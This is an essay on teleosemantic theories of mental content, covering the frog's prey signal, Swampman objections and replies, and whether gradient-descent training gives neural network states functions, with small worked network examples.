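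Dretske saw that it is hard to say what a state represents in a creature that cannot learn. His example is bacteria with tiny internal magnets that steer them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby will make them swim up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets are for indicating oxygen-free surroundings, but not if they are for indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 he concluded that a state has definite content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Like Fodor's reply about cows, this requirement is meant to ensure that there is no fixed list of nearer causes that the state could represent instead of the distant one.

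If the frog's response is innate and the frog can't learn new ways of spotting prey, its signal has no definite content on this view. That is a serious problem, since much of perception may be innate, and by 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement. Without that requirement, his theory probably implies that the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". If small moving things other than flies sometimes trigger the signal, the probability of a fly given the signal is less than one, so the signal has never strictly indicated flies. But the light reaching the eye then also becomes a candidate for the signal's content again. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails.

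Nicholas Shea's theory doesn't require a system to divide neatly into producers and users of signals. One of its two ingredients is a *task function*, a stabilised outcome that the system brings about in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. An outcome can be stabilised by natural selection, by learning or by helping the individual to survive. Shea also allows functions that come from deliberate design. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light just about has a task function, but one that responds only to temperature does not.

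The other input is an exploitable relation between the system's inner states and the world. This may be a correlation, or a correspondence in structure like the one between a map and a town.

Frogs can catch prey at many different locations, evolution has stabilised this behaviour, and each frog's past catches have helped keep it alive. The signal that triggers snapping correlates both with small, dark, moving things and with food. If, on Shea's account, the signal's content depends on the correlation that explains how snapping achieves its outcome, the content is probably "food", because catching specks of dirt doesn't feed a frog. That would put Shea closer to Millikan than to Neander, although a different description of the outcome might make the content "fly".

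These contents disagree about which signals are mistakes:

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A housefly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small edible beetle crawling past | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A dark pellet rolling past | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| An experimenter's hand, in a brain-damaged frog | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

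### Why critics call the content indeterminate

Fodor used the frog to argue that functions can't settle what a state represents. Suppose that every fly in the frog's surroundings is a small, dark, moving thing, and that nothing else there fits that description. Then whenever the frog's ancestors snapped at a small, dark, moving thing, they snapped at a fly, and snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. We can describe the visual system as a fly detector or as a detector of small, dark, moving things, and nothing in its history makes either description wrong. Boghossian says that facts about function "go soft at precisely the point" where the disjunction problem arises.

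The difficulty doesn't depend on this unrealistic assumption. Neander describes antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form increased their uptake of oxygen, so they could move to higher ground with richer pasture, which improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Selection favoured it for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog's signal responded to something small and dark and helped the tongue to catch it, which nourished the frog and helped it leave more offspring. The signal might therefore mean "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer" just as well as "fly".

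Papineau answers with the idea of a *specific* function, which he takes from Neander. The heart is for pumping blood and, by doing so, for circulating oxygen. But if oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may lie in the lungs, so the heart's specific function is pumping. In the same way, the prey-catching system has performed its specific function once it has caught an insect, even if the stomach then fails to digest it. The signal belongs to the prey-catching system, because we need to mention it only when we analyse that system into its parts. Papineau concludes that the signal means "flying insect", though he had earlier thought its content indeterminate.

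This seems to work against "stomach filler", but it settles only how far along the chain of effects to go, not how to describe what the frog catches. Papineau rules out "small, dark thing" because a frog gains nothing from catching dirt. But a frog gains as much from a crawling beetle as from a fly, so by that reasoning the content should be "edible thing".

Nicholas Agar proposes another candidate, "small, dark, moving frog food", which combines the properties. Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", arguing that the nature of flies explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nutrition so often go together. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in the lack of a definite answer. Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to vagueness and adds that it would explain why philosophers keep disagreeing about the frog.

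Millikan's theory and Neander's each assign the frog's state a fairly definite content, so the indeterminacy objection alone doesn't refute either. But the frog's history includes both what its tongue mechanisms needed and what its visual system responded to, so anyone who says that history fixes content still has to explain why one of these facts fixes it and the other doesn't.

### Letting explanation decide

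One answer is to look at how scientists use content. Neander argues that they attribute content to a frog's visual states to explain what its visual system can do. If a researcher moves dummies past a frog, their size and movement help predict whether it snaps, but their nutritional value doesn't. So "small, dark, moving thing" is a more useful description of what the frog represents than "food". Standard theories of vision also hold that the brain represents a thing's visible surface before anything deeper, such as whether it is good to eat. Neander and Peter Schulte object that, on Millikan's account, the frog represents food without representing how the food looks. If the aim is to explain vision, this is a good reason to prefer Neander's answer.

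"Food" better explains why frogs snap at all, and why snapping usually does them good. Paul Pietroski illustrated the contrast with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu represent red. They would happily join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag in the middle. Neander's theory gives the same result. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". She asks how else a tortoise could represent its food as food, since being nutritious is invisible and could not cause a perception.

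Papineau thinks that what the state represents depends on what else it does. If detecting red only ever sends the kimu uphill, it isn't odd to say that the state represents safety from predators. If it also leads them to apples and away from blood, "red" explains why those other actions succeed and "predator-free" doesn't. This suggests that it is hard to say what the frog's signal represents partly because the signal has only one use. A person who sees a dark speck may eat it, brush it off the table or point it out to a friend, and these actions depend on different facts about the speck. Bergman also thinks there are good reasons to suppose that the frog's indeterminacy doesn't extend to human beliefs.

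So explanation does rule out some candidates for what the frog's state represents, because nobody studying frogs has any use for "reproduction enhancer" or "uninfected food with no crow nearby". It still leaves "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", which answer different questions about the same animal. If the choice between them depends on which question a scientist is asking, then content is partly a gloss, as Egan holds, and history alone doesn't fix it. To avoid this conclusion, Neander has to say that content is for explaining perceptual capacities, at least in simple perception, and Millikan has to deny it.

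### Thoughts that no ancestor had

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious objection is instead that selection seems too crude to explain sophisticated thoughts. Quarks have always been everywhere, so no ancestor could have gained anything by noticing when they were present. And a desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree is too new to have a history of selection.

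Papineau could reply that selection and reward give content to some basic beliefs and desires, and so to the concepts that make them up, and that people can then recombine these concepts into a desire about a phone and a tree. Millikan relies on mechanisms that selection has shaped for learning. A mechanism for recognising faces can acquire the purpose of recognising a particular face that no ancestor ever saw. Both proposals show how a new thought could get its content from an old history. Neither yet explains how people get from thoughts about food and faces to thoughts about quarks, but no other naturalistic theory of content has explained this either.

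## Whether Swampman refutes the historical accounts

No selection has shaped Swampman, so theories that ground content in selection imply that its states are about nothing. Many people find this hard to believe, and critics have turned their disbelief into an argument:

1. If content requires a history of selection, none of Swampman's states has content.
2. Some of Swampman's states do have content.
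3. So content does not require a history of selection.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the selection theory of meaning has to reject one of the premises or show that the conclusion is not a serious problem for the theory. The theory counts learning as a form of selection, but Swampman has learned nothing either.

The premise that some of Swampman's states have content is modest. Swampman may be unable to think about particular people it has never met, but if it is standing in a pool, it seems to notice that the water is wet and to want to reach the dry bank. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends selection-based theories of content but agrees that denying this would seem odd. Ryder, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, informally surveyed colleagues who share his naturalistic outlook and found that Swampman was their main reason for rejecting these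 theories.

### Swampcows and heart attacks

Ruth Millikan replies in *On Swampkinds* that the members of some kinds are alike because they share a past. Every copy of *Moby Dick* begins with the same words because printers copied them from one original. Tigers resemble one another because they share ancestors, so an animal without those ancestors isn't a tiger, however closely it resembles one. Swampman resembles human beings only by coincidence, so on this view it isn't human, and what we have learned about humans gives us no reason to expect the same of Swampman.

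One might object that we can predict a great deal about Swampman because it is stipulated to be a physical duplicate of a man. Millikan can answer that these predictions rely on the stipulation, and that someone who knew only that a random assembly of molecules had walked out of a swamp could not even infer that it had a liver. But this doesn't settle whether Swampman thinks. An animal needs tiger ancestors to be a tiger but not to have stripes, and Millikan still has to show that having beliefs depends on history in the way that being a tiger does.

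Karen Neander's reply, also from 1996, uses a swampcow, a chance duplicate of a cow. Biologists who classify animals by descent wouldn't count it as a cow, and on the selected-effects account its heart has no function, because no earlier hearts explain why it is there. She thinks that if we can accept this about the swampcow, we should be able to accept that Swampman has no beliefs.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, adds a case in which a man has a heart attack just as his duplicate forms, clutching its chest in the same way. Lalor says that something is wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, because its heart was never supposed to pump. Many people will think something is wrong with the duplicate too, since it may be about to die. Lalor also mentions Christopher Boorse, who in 1976 imagined biologists discovering that lions had sprung into existence by chance.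 Boorse thought the biologists wouldn't conclude that everything they had said about the functions of lions' organs was false.

Fred Dretske imagines a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel, and he expects us to agree that the copy's fuel gauge doesn't represent the level in its tank. That seems right, but a gauge has meaning only because people interpret it, and nobody has built or used this one. Thoughts need no interpreter, so Swampman's might still have content.

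None of these replies affects how selection explains error in ordinary creatures. But they do imply that Swampman never makes a mistake, even when it reaches for a branch and its hand closes on air.

### Belief and water

Papineau used to argue that a good theory should be allowed to overrule intuitions about Swampman. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), he explains that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed his mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought that it might be wrong simply because they were conscious. But most meat eaters believe that cows are conscious. They think it is wrong to kill and eat humans because humans make plans and form relationships, and a creature without contentful states could do neither.

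David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson raised a similar problem about brain implants. Suppose a silicon part forms by fluke in a laboratory, and surgeons use it to restore a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs. If it works perfectly, the patient has no reason to complain that it lacks a history of selection.

Papineau's new reply distinguishes the role that beliefs play from the states that play it. People recognise water as the colourless, odourless, drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that H2O is the liquid that fits this description. A traveller dying of thirst would happily drink XYZ, but nobody thinks this shows that water isn't H2O. In the same way, Papineau says, we would care about Swamppeople because they would have states that play the role of beliefs. His theory claims only that selected states play this role in the actual world, so imaginary creatures are no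 evidence against it, though real Swamppeople would be. A few could perhaps be set aside as exceptions, but if there were many, the theory would be false.

Whether Swampman has beliefs then depends on what the word "belief" refers to. He has none if it refers to the kind of state that plays the role of belief in our world, but he does have beliefs if it refers to the role itself, or to whatever plays that role in the imagined situation. In 2001 Papineau left both options open.

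Allowing that Swampman could have beliefs weakens the theory considerably, because content would then not require selection. Selection would only explain how the creatures that actually have content came to have it, and something else would have to explain what makes some of Swampman's beliefs false.

### Whether selection is to content as H2O is to water

The comparison with water also needs an argument. Peter Schulte pointed out in 2020 that water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but nobody thinks this is what makes something water. H2O is a better candidate because this chemical structure explains the properties by which we recognise water. We recognise beliefs by what they do now, and Schulte argues that their history doesn't explain this, because Swampman's states do the same things without it. Papineau agrees that the parallel with water is "something to be shown, not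 assumed", and he tries to show it in his 2022 paper.

Papineau's argument starts from the way properties cluster. Water's density doesn't cause its electrical conductivity, or the other way round, yet all samples under the same conditions share both. Their molecular structure explains why the properties go together, so he takes it to be the essence of water. For other kinds, the explanation lies in the past. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, wide mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop, because they live by catching insects in flight and evolved under similar pressures.

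Papineau thinks that animals' representational systems form such a kind. Most of them have a range of signals for a range of circumstances, as when a frog's signals distinguish insects in different places. Most also recognise the same thing under varied conditions, as when a monkey spots a leopard from different angles or when it is partly hidden. Many build complex representations out of simpler ones, such as shapes out of edges, and conditioning adjusts all of these systems. They evolved separately many times, so a common ancestor can't explain what they share. They share these features because selection favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau concludes that this selection is the essence of representation and that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent", a firmer verdict than he gave in 2001.

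This answers Schulte, because history can explain why the features cluster even if it can't explain how they work in one individual. But it is less clear that belonging to a cluster requires whatever explains the cluster. Suppose lightning produces a perfect copy of a swallow. On Papineau's account the copy isn't an aerial insectivore, even if it catches and eats flies in the air. He could reply that he means a scientific kind, not everything that eats that way. But then his conclusion about Swampman is also about a scientific kind, and Swampman might still think in the sense the critics had in mind. Papineau himself allows that analysing representation without history can be "perfectly productive", and that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

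### Whether an imaginary creature can count

Daniel Dennett refuses to weigh such cases. Replying to his critics in *Get Real* (1994), he groups Swampman with cow-sharks and other creatures that are logically possible but, he suggests, impossible under the laws of nature. Philosophers who ask what would make it true that such a creature has beliefs want an answer that holds in every logically possible world. Dennett sees no reason to want such an answer unless one believes in essences of a kind he rejects.

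Papineau can't use this argument, since his own reply relies on essences. It also isn't obvious that the laws of nature rule out Swampman, though it is wildly improbable. In any case, Dennett's refusal does little to support the historical accounts. Swampman's behaviour is as predictable as anyone's, so on Dennett's own view it has beliefs.

Louise Antony defended Swampman's standing as a counterexample in the 1996 symposium to which Millikan and Neander also contributed. There is a good case for taking the example seriously. A theory of what content is should have consequences for creatures that don't exist, just as a theory of what gold is has consequences for lumps of metal that nobody has made. Much of the support for the externalism that historical accounts build on comes from another imaginary case, Twin Earth, so a philosopher who relies on Putnam's verdict there can't ignore Swampman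 just because Swampman isn't real.

Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that a similar objection can be made using only organisms that actually exist. Such an objection might use new mutations. Suppose a frog is born with a mutation that gives it a new signal, set off by a kind of prey that other frogs can't see, and it catches this prey from the start. The signal already seems to be about the prey, though selection hasn't yet favoured it. A theorist who requires selection over generations has to say that this frog's signal means nothing, while the same signal in its distant descendants means something. If such a case occurred, Papineau couldn't dismiss it as imaginary, though he might treat it as a rare exception or say that learning quickly gives the signal a function.

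Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, suggests treating the story as an illustration of how scientists reason about representation rather than as an example of something that has representations. Swampman's not existing would then not matter. A neuroscientist who wants to know what a cell represents varies what the animal sees and records how the cell responds, and could run the same experiment on Swampman. If the results would justify the same conclusion in both cases, the method doesn't seem to depend on ancestry. A defender of the historical accounts could answer that scientists take for granted that the animal has an evolutionary history.

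### Ryder's attempt to explain the intuition away

Ryder accepts that Swampman's states lack true or false content, but he thinks this becomes easier to believe once we see how much Swampman has in common with Davidson. His argument depends on a theory called SINBAD, according to which the cortex builds models of regularities in the world. He compares the cortex to a machine that takes a mould of a hat and produces a small plastic copy. The copy represents that particular hat because the hat was its template and the machine was designed to copy shapes. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. Ryder thinks that all of Swampman's brain cells are like the blob, because nothing in the world served as their template.

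A structure in Swampman's brain still corresponds to the layout of Davidson's house, and Swampman can use it to find his way around, just as a hiker could use a rock that happened to have the same shape as the house. Ryder calls the content we can ascribe on this basis "pragmatic." Swampman's brain also distinguishes believing from wanting, because on Ryder's theory the distinction depends on how the brain uses a structure. In one mode the structure follows sensory input, and in another it guides action. So Ryder thinks Swampman has beliefs and desires without real content, though we can usefully talk as if they had it.

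The theory can explain Davidson's errors. If he takes an elm for a beech, he is wrong because beeches were the template for the model he is applying. There is no such fact about Swampman, and Ryder says that only convenience favours describing its brain as an accurate model of this world rather than a wildly inaccurate model of a strange one. To support this, he imagines a creature formed by chance that resembles Millikan, but whose brain matches the world so badly that it can hardly function. Ryder thinks we wouldn't credit it with many false beliefs about cats and universities, but would be more inclined to credit Millikan with them if someone scrambled her own brain into the same state.

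That comparison is some evidence that history matters to error, at least when a brain matches the world badly, but Swampman's brain matches it well. Suppose Davidson left a spare key under the doormat and somebody has since moved it. Swampman lifts the mat, finds nothing and looks puzzled. Apart from the key, its internal model fits this house and no other, which seems enough to say it was wrong about the key. Ryder can call this pragmatic error, but it explains what Swampman did as well as a false belief would. History seems to be needed only where several things fit a structure equally well, as with elms and beeches. Ryder also accepts that his argument would need revising if SINBAD, or something like it, turned out to be false.

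### Content that comes with feedback

Another response is that Swampman can acquire content after it forms. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content but thinks its states gain content as it interacts with its surroundings and feedback stabilises the behaviour that works. This fits his account of function, which doesn't require natural selection. Swampman can then also make mistakes, such as reaching for a shadow after it has learned to grasp branches.

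Millikan and Neander don't think that Swampman could acquire real beliefs by learning. As Lalor explains, they hold that learning has to build on perceptual abilities, such as detecting edges, that evolution has given a function. Swampman has no such abilities, so it can only do something that resembles learning. Neander calls this "replica-learning" and thinks it could produce only replica-beliefs.

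Lalor thinks Swamppeople can acquire content much sooner. He notes that if they had children, evolution would have selected the parents' states for their success, so the children's states could have content. He thinks even one generation without content is too many, and looks for a process like selection that could take place within a single act.

Suppose a fly is bothering Lalor when his duplicate forms, so that both start to wave a hand. The duplicate will soon stop if there is no fly near it, but if there is one, its eyes will follow the fly and it will mutter about it. Lalor argues that by then the duplicate's states are about the fly, because feedback from the fly helps keep the relevant brain structures in use. In his view, a structure has a function when a cause of this kind helps keep it there, whether that cause is evolution, learning or a moment's feedback. He compares Swampman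 to somebody who rides a bicycle at the first attempt. We wouldn't deny that she is riding it just because she never practised.

Some contact with the environment is necessary, however. Lalor imagines moving Swampman from planet to planet, each with its own fly-like insect, so quickly that it never completes an act of perception. He says its states would then have no content. Even in ordinary conditions, Swampman would acquire content piece by piece. Its first apparent desire to climb a beech isn't about beeches until it gets feedback from something connected with them, such as a passer-by who tells it where to find one.

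Lalor's account has trouble explaining error because of how it differs from Shea's. If one act both gives a state its content and applies that content, it is hard to see how the act could be mistaken. Suppose the first thing Swampman treats as a fly is a floating seed, which it follows with its eyes and waves away. The feedback keeps the same structures in use, so by Lalor's reasoning the state seems to be about the seed, or about small drifting things in general. Swampman could be wrong about flies only after enough encounters to favour flies over seeds as what the state is about. By then Swampman has a short history, and the account is close to Shea's.

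### Functions without a past

One could also accept that content doesn't require a history and base functions on something else. Papineau concedes that we could then explain behaviour almost as well. If a frog's signal is true when there is an insect in front of the frog, we can predict when its tongue will catch something, and the frog's ancestry adds nothing to the prediction.

Error is a harder test. Lalor argues that without selection, Swampman's parts are not supposed to do anything, so its states cannot get anything wrong. Papineau disagrees, because any theory that gives states truth conditions already separates the true ones from the false ones. That is correct, but a theory without history still has to explain what fixes those conditions, and the main proposals do so with varying success.

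On Robert Cummins's account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the whole, so Swampman's heart has the function of pumping from the moment it forms. Malfunction is already hard to explain on this account, and Swampman makes it harder. A defender can't say that a faulty part is unusual for its type, because Swampman has no type, unless resemblance to humans is enough to give him one. Content raises the same problem, because a state that regularly misleads Swampman contributes confusion to the whole, and nothing in the account makes that a failure.

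John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a part has a function when it gives a creature a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. A propensity needn't show itself on every occasion. A glass can be fragile without breaking, and a kind of signal can tend to help a creature survive even if it sometimes misfires. On this account, then, a part can occasionally fail at its function, but a part so badly damaged that it has lost the propensity has no function to fail at. The account must also specify Swampman's natural habitat without mentioning where Swampman came from.

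Bence Nanay ties functions to what would happen in other possible situations. Roughly, a heart has the function of pumping if its pumping would help the animal survive or reproduce in situations not too different from the actual one. A heart that can't pump still meets this condition, because the animal would benefit if it did. Nanay's account therefore handles malfunction better than the other two, and it applies to Swampman immediately. Its weak point is the phrase "not too different". A heart that also filtered poisons would be useful, but nobody thinks that filtering poisons is a function of hearts. Nanay therefore has to count situations where the heart pumps as close to the actual one and situations where it filters poisons as too different. If the heart is badly damaged, it isn't obvious that the situations where it pumps are closer.

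A related proposal, success semantics, leaves out biological functions. It goes back to Frank Ramsey, and J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990. On this view, a belief is true when the actions it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires, and a desire is for whatever outcome typically results from it and ends it. If a thirsty Swampman walks to an empty well, its belief that there is water in the well is false, because acting on it doesn't end the thirst. So the account explains error without mentioning the past. But when Swampman has only just formed, nothing has yet ended any of its desires, so "typically" has to mean what would usually happen. Swampman's present dispositions could settle that.

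In a forum post titled *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski holds that the meaning of something is what it has been optimised to reflect. He distinguishes two senses of "optimised". In the historical sense, some process must have done the optimising. In the structural sense, a thing is optimised if we can predict it well by supposing that it is, just as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that she wants to win. Swampman's thoughts are optimised in the structural sense, since we can predict much about them by assuming that they will mostly match its surroundings.

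The drawback, Demski says, is that accidents can have meaning. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas will form the marks "1+1=2", and if structure is all that matters, those marks mean something. Historical optimisation avoids this result. Demski thinks it could still allow Swampman to have meaningful thoughts fairly soon, because his brain would begin optimising them as he looked around. Demski doesn't think the arguments settle which sense to choose.

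The structural version can explain why Swampman is sometimes wrong. If nearly all its beliefs about the house are accurate, its mistaken belief about the key is an exception to a pattern best explained as optimised for accuracy. But the structural version doesn't work for isolated marks. If "1+1=2" in the gas has meaning because it fits the facts so well, then "1+1=3" seems to mean nothing because it doesn't fit them, and a mark that can only be true doesn't represent anything.

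James Diacoumis, whose earlier comment had prompted Demski to write, replied that the gas has no meaning because no mechanism produces the marks for another mechanism to use. This requirement rules out the gas but not Swampman, who has both kinds of mechanism, connected in the same way as ours. It also allows for error, since a visual state can send the hand to the wrong place. But Diacoumis acknowledges a difficulty. The same visual state may guide the hand, feed a memory and prompt a remark. A history of selection can identify which mechanism the state is for, but if only present structure counts, something other than the past has to settle which of these uses fixes what the state means.

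## Whether training by gradient descent is the right kind of history

Unlike Swampman, a trained neural network has a long history that a historical account of content could draw on, because a series of small corrections set each of its weights. If natural selection gave functions to hearts and to frogs' visual signals, training might give functions to a network's activations.

The table compares gradient descent with natural selection and with the learning of Fred Dretske's pigeon, which gets a reward for pecking only when a light is red.

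| | Natural selection | The pigeon | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | many organisms | one pigeon | one network |
| Variation | random mutations | different pecks on different trials | small changes to the current weights |
| Copying | parents pass on genes | none | none |
| What lasts | variants whose bearers leave more offspring | responses that brought rewards | weights that keep the loss low |
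| Direction of change | mutations don't aim at fitness | pecking varies, and reward strengthens some of it | calculated to lower the loss |

Anyone who accepts that the pigeon's learning gives its inner state a function can't reject gradient descent just because it lacks a population or offspring. The difference in the last row is bigger. A finch with a longer beak has to exist before selection can favour it, and a pigeon has to peck before it gets a reward. In pre-training, the program calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, without trying each change separately. It then overwrites the old weights, so different versions of the network never compete.

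Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, which is closer to selection among rivals, but they choose after training has shaped each network. Reinforcement learning in post-training is closer to the pigeon's case, because it rewards responses the model has produced.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has to output a number y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It receives two inputs. The first, x1, always equals y. The second, x2, equals y 90% of the time and −y the rest of the time. The network's output is

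ŷ = w1x1 + w2x2

and the loss L is the average of (y − ŷ)². Both weights start at zero.

On average, x1 times y is 1, while x2 times y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average of x1 times x2 is also 0.8. The gradients are therefore

∂L/∂w1 = −2(1 − w1 − 0.8w2)

∂L/∂w2 = −2(0.8 − 0.8w1 − w2)

At the start these are −2 and −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves w1 to 0.2 and w2 to 0.16, a ratio of 1 to 0.8. So training first increases both weights in proportion to how well each input tracks y.

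As w1 grows, less of the error remains for x2 to correct. The second weight peaks at about 0.36 on the sixth step and then falls. After 100 steps the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01, and they converge to 1 and 0, where both gradients are zero.

The finished network's output still matches x2 nine times out of ten. Training removed the network's reliance on x2, so the match is a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. Someone who noticed the match but didn't know the training history might think the network's job was to detect x2.

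### Which definitions gradient descent meets

Karen Neander's definition of function refers to ancestors that reproduced and to the genes behind a trait, so it excludes gradient descent. Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for evolution by natural selection also exclude it. They require a population whose members vary, variants that survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring that resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

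But the basic idea of a selected effect requires only that something a trait did in the past explains why the trait is still there, whether it was copied or kept. Justin Garson's argument about competing neural connections relies on differential retention. The connections have no offspring, but some last because of what they do. The two weights in the example behave in much the same way.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) applies this idea to large networks by treating their random starting weights as a stock of variation, from which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the others. On this view, a single network contains something like a population. The idea works less well for the small example, where both weights start at zero and so don't differ until training begins.

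Retention alone can't be enough to give something a function. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica dissolve and the quartz remains because it is more resistant, but nobody thinks its hardness is for resisting weathering. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) compares such cases to a sieve, which filters existing things and produces no new variants.

Arthur proposes a category called cumulative selection, which is broader than natural selection. It requires that a system's features keep varying at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as those just before it. The system doesn't have to belong to a population. Arthur illustrates this by adapting an example from Richard Dawkins, in which a single lock with 23 lettered wheels has to spell out a line from *Hamlet*. If all the wheels spin once a second, producing the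 line would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops when it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes at most.

Arthur includes neural networks among his examples. Gradient descent isn't a sieve, because each batch of data changes the weights again. It also makes some states last longer than others, since weights change quickly where the loss is steep and hardly at all near a minimum. It is less clear whether gradient descent meets the requirement of random variation. Each batch is random, but the update always points towards a lower loss on the examples in it.

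A mathematical result makes this difference look smaller. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied training networks by random mutation, where each mutation is kept or rejected according to its effect on the loss. They proved that for very small mutations, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and that the noise averages out over many separate runs. In their simulations, the correspondence also held for mutations of realistic size.

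A historical theorist can't treat this result as decisive, because on a historical theory similar things can have different functions if they came about differently. But the result does suggest that calculating the direction of each change doesn't make gradient descent very different from selection. In both methods, weights change as they do because of how the changes affect the loss.

A mutation spreads because of what it has done, whereas a gradient step happens because of what it will probably do, so one might still object that training is more like planning. But the next batch tests the new weights, and later steps undo changes that have stopped helping, as they did with w2. A weight that has kept its value through thousands of updates has kept it partly because of how it has performed.

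Dretske's theory fits the two-weight network well. As with the pigeon, training gives x1 control of the output because of what x1 indicates, and x1 indicates y in his strict sense, since the probability of y given x1 is one. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think language models more clearly go through something like learning than through selection, but note that learning may be enough for theories like Nicholas Shea's.

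Ruth Millikan and Neander set a stricter standard. They deny that a newly formed Swampman can really learn, because it has no abilities with evolved functions to build on. A network with random starting weights has none either, so by their standard the problem with gradient descent is that it starts from something without functions, not that it lacks a population.

### Removing the conditions that belong to humans

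Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights comes from its role in reducing the loss. They accept that weights don't change at random but think this doesn't matter, because any such optimisation process provides a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

They seem right about randomness, which plays no part in explaining error. Millikan's explanation of why a frog is mistaken to snap at a dark pellet would be the same even if some unknown process had steered its ancestors' mutations.

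But it doesn't follow that every state of a trained network has a function. Training may be directed at a low loss and still produce many states that do nothing to lower it, just as natural selection produced hearts that thump, although the sound doesn't help the animal survive. To show that a particular activation has a function, we would need evidence that it, or the weights that produce it, helped to reduce the loss.

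Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give a more general reason to relax the conditions on selection. They are externalists about the content of AI systems, but they think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings. They propose looking for the general pattern behind the human version of a theory and asking whether an AI system fits it. Saul Kripke, for example, held that a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, provided that later speakers use it to refer to the same thing. A neural network has never taken part in naming anything, but something in its past might fix what its states refer to in a similar way. By the same reasoning, genes and offspring might be details of how selection works in animals rather than essential to how it confers functions.

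Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives people credit scores. It gives Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wonders what makes the number a judgement about her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question. The bank then explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting its weights to bring its scores closer to those that human assessors had given. With different data, the same network could have ended up judging people's political affiliations or their favourite films.

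This shows that SmartCredit's initial design doesn't settle what its scores mean. It doesn't yet show that history does, because different training data would also have produced different weights, and someone could hold that the weights settle the meaning.

Removing every condition that suits animals better than machines would also be risky, because it might leave only persistence, which even quartz has. A sensible rule would be to keep whatever conditions a theory needs to explain misrepresentation. Cappelen and Dever agree that we need guidance of this kind, and they suggest favouring theories that maximise what interpreters can come to know. That aim is reasonable for a bank's customers, but it relies on interpreters, which is awkward if we want to know whether a network's states would mean anything without them.

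### A network with nothing to lose

A hungry pigeon benefits from getting food, and a frog that keeps missing flies will starve, but a network gains nothing from a low loss. The same training program would raise the loss if someone changed a minus sign to a plus, so it can seem that the network's errors are errors only by somebody else's standard.

However, selected-effects theories don't require the individual that has a trait to benefit from it. The honeybees that dance are workers, which rarely reproduce, and their dances have a function because earlier dances helped the hive. It also doesn't matter if people chose the standard for selection. Shepherds decided which dogs to breed from, but a collie that chases a plastic bag because it looks like a stray lamb has made a mistake whether or not a shepherd is there to interpret it. So a critic who says that a system must have a stake in its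 own success is adding a condition to the theory. One could defend the addition by arguing that nothing can go wrong for a system to which nothing matters, but that would be a different theory, which no longer explains error mainly by selection.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a deeper objection about how any physical system first comes to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection itself doesn't presuppose meaning, but argues that teleosemantic theories apply only to states that a downstream part of the system already uses to guide behaviour. In Wu's view, these theories can explain which content such states have, but not how the system came to use states in this way, because they assume that it already does. Wu objects that Dretske's account of the learning period likewise assumes the machinery that learning is supposed to recruit.

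A small network shows what is right about this. Suppose the target y always equals the input x, which is multiplied by a weight w and then by a second weight v, so the output is ŷ = vwx. The loss is (1 − vw)², and its gradient with respect to w is −2v(1 − vw). If v starts at zero, nothing later in the network uses what w produces, and the gradient for w is zero, so the first update leaves w unchanged. If both weights start at zero, training never changes either of them.

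But it takes very little to start the process. Suppose w starts at zero and v at 0.1, chosen at random. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves w to 0.02 and leaves v unchanged. The second moves v to about 0.104, and the two weights then grow together until their product is 1. Training presupposes use only in the thin sense that one number affects another, and the more organised use develops alongside the state that it uses.

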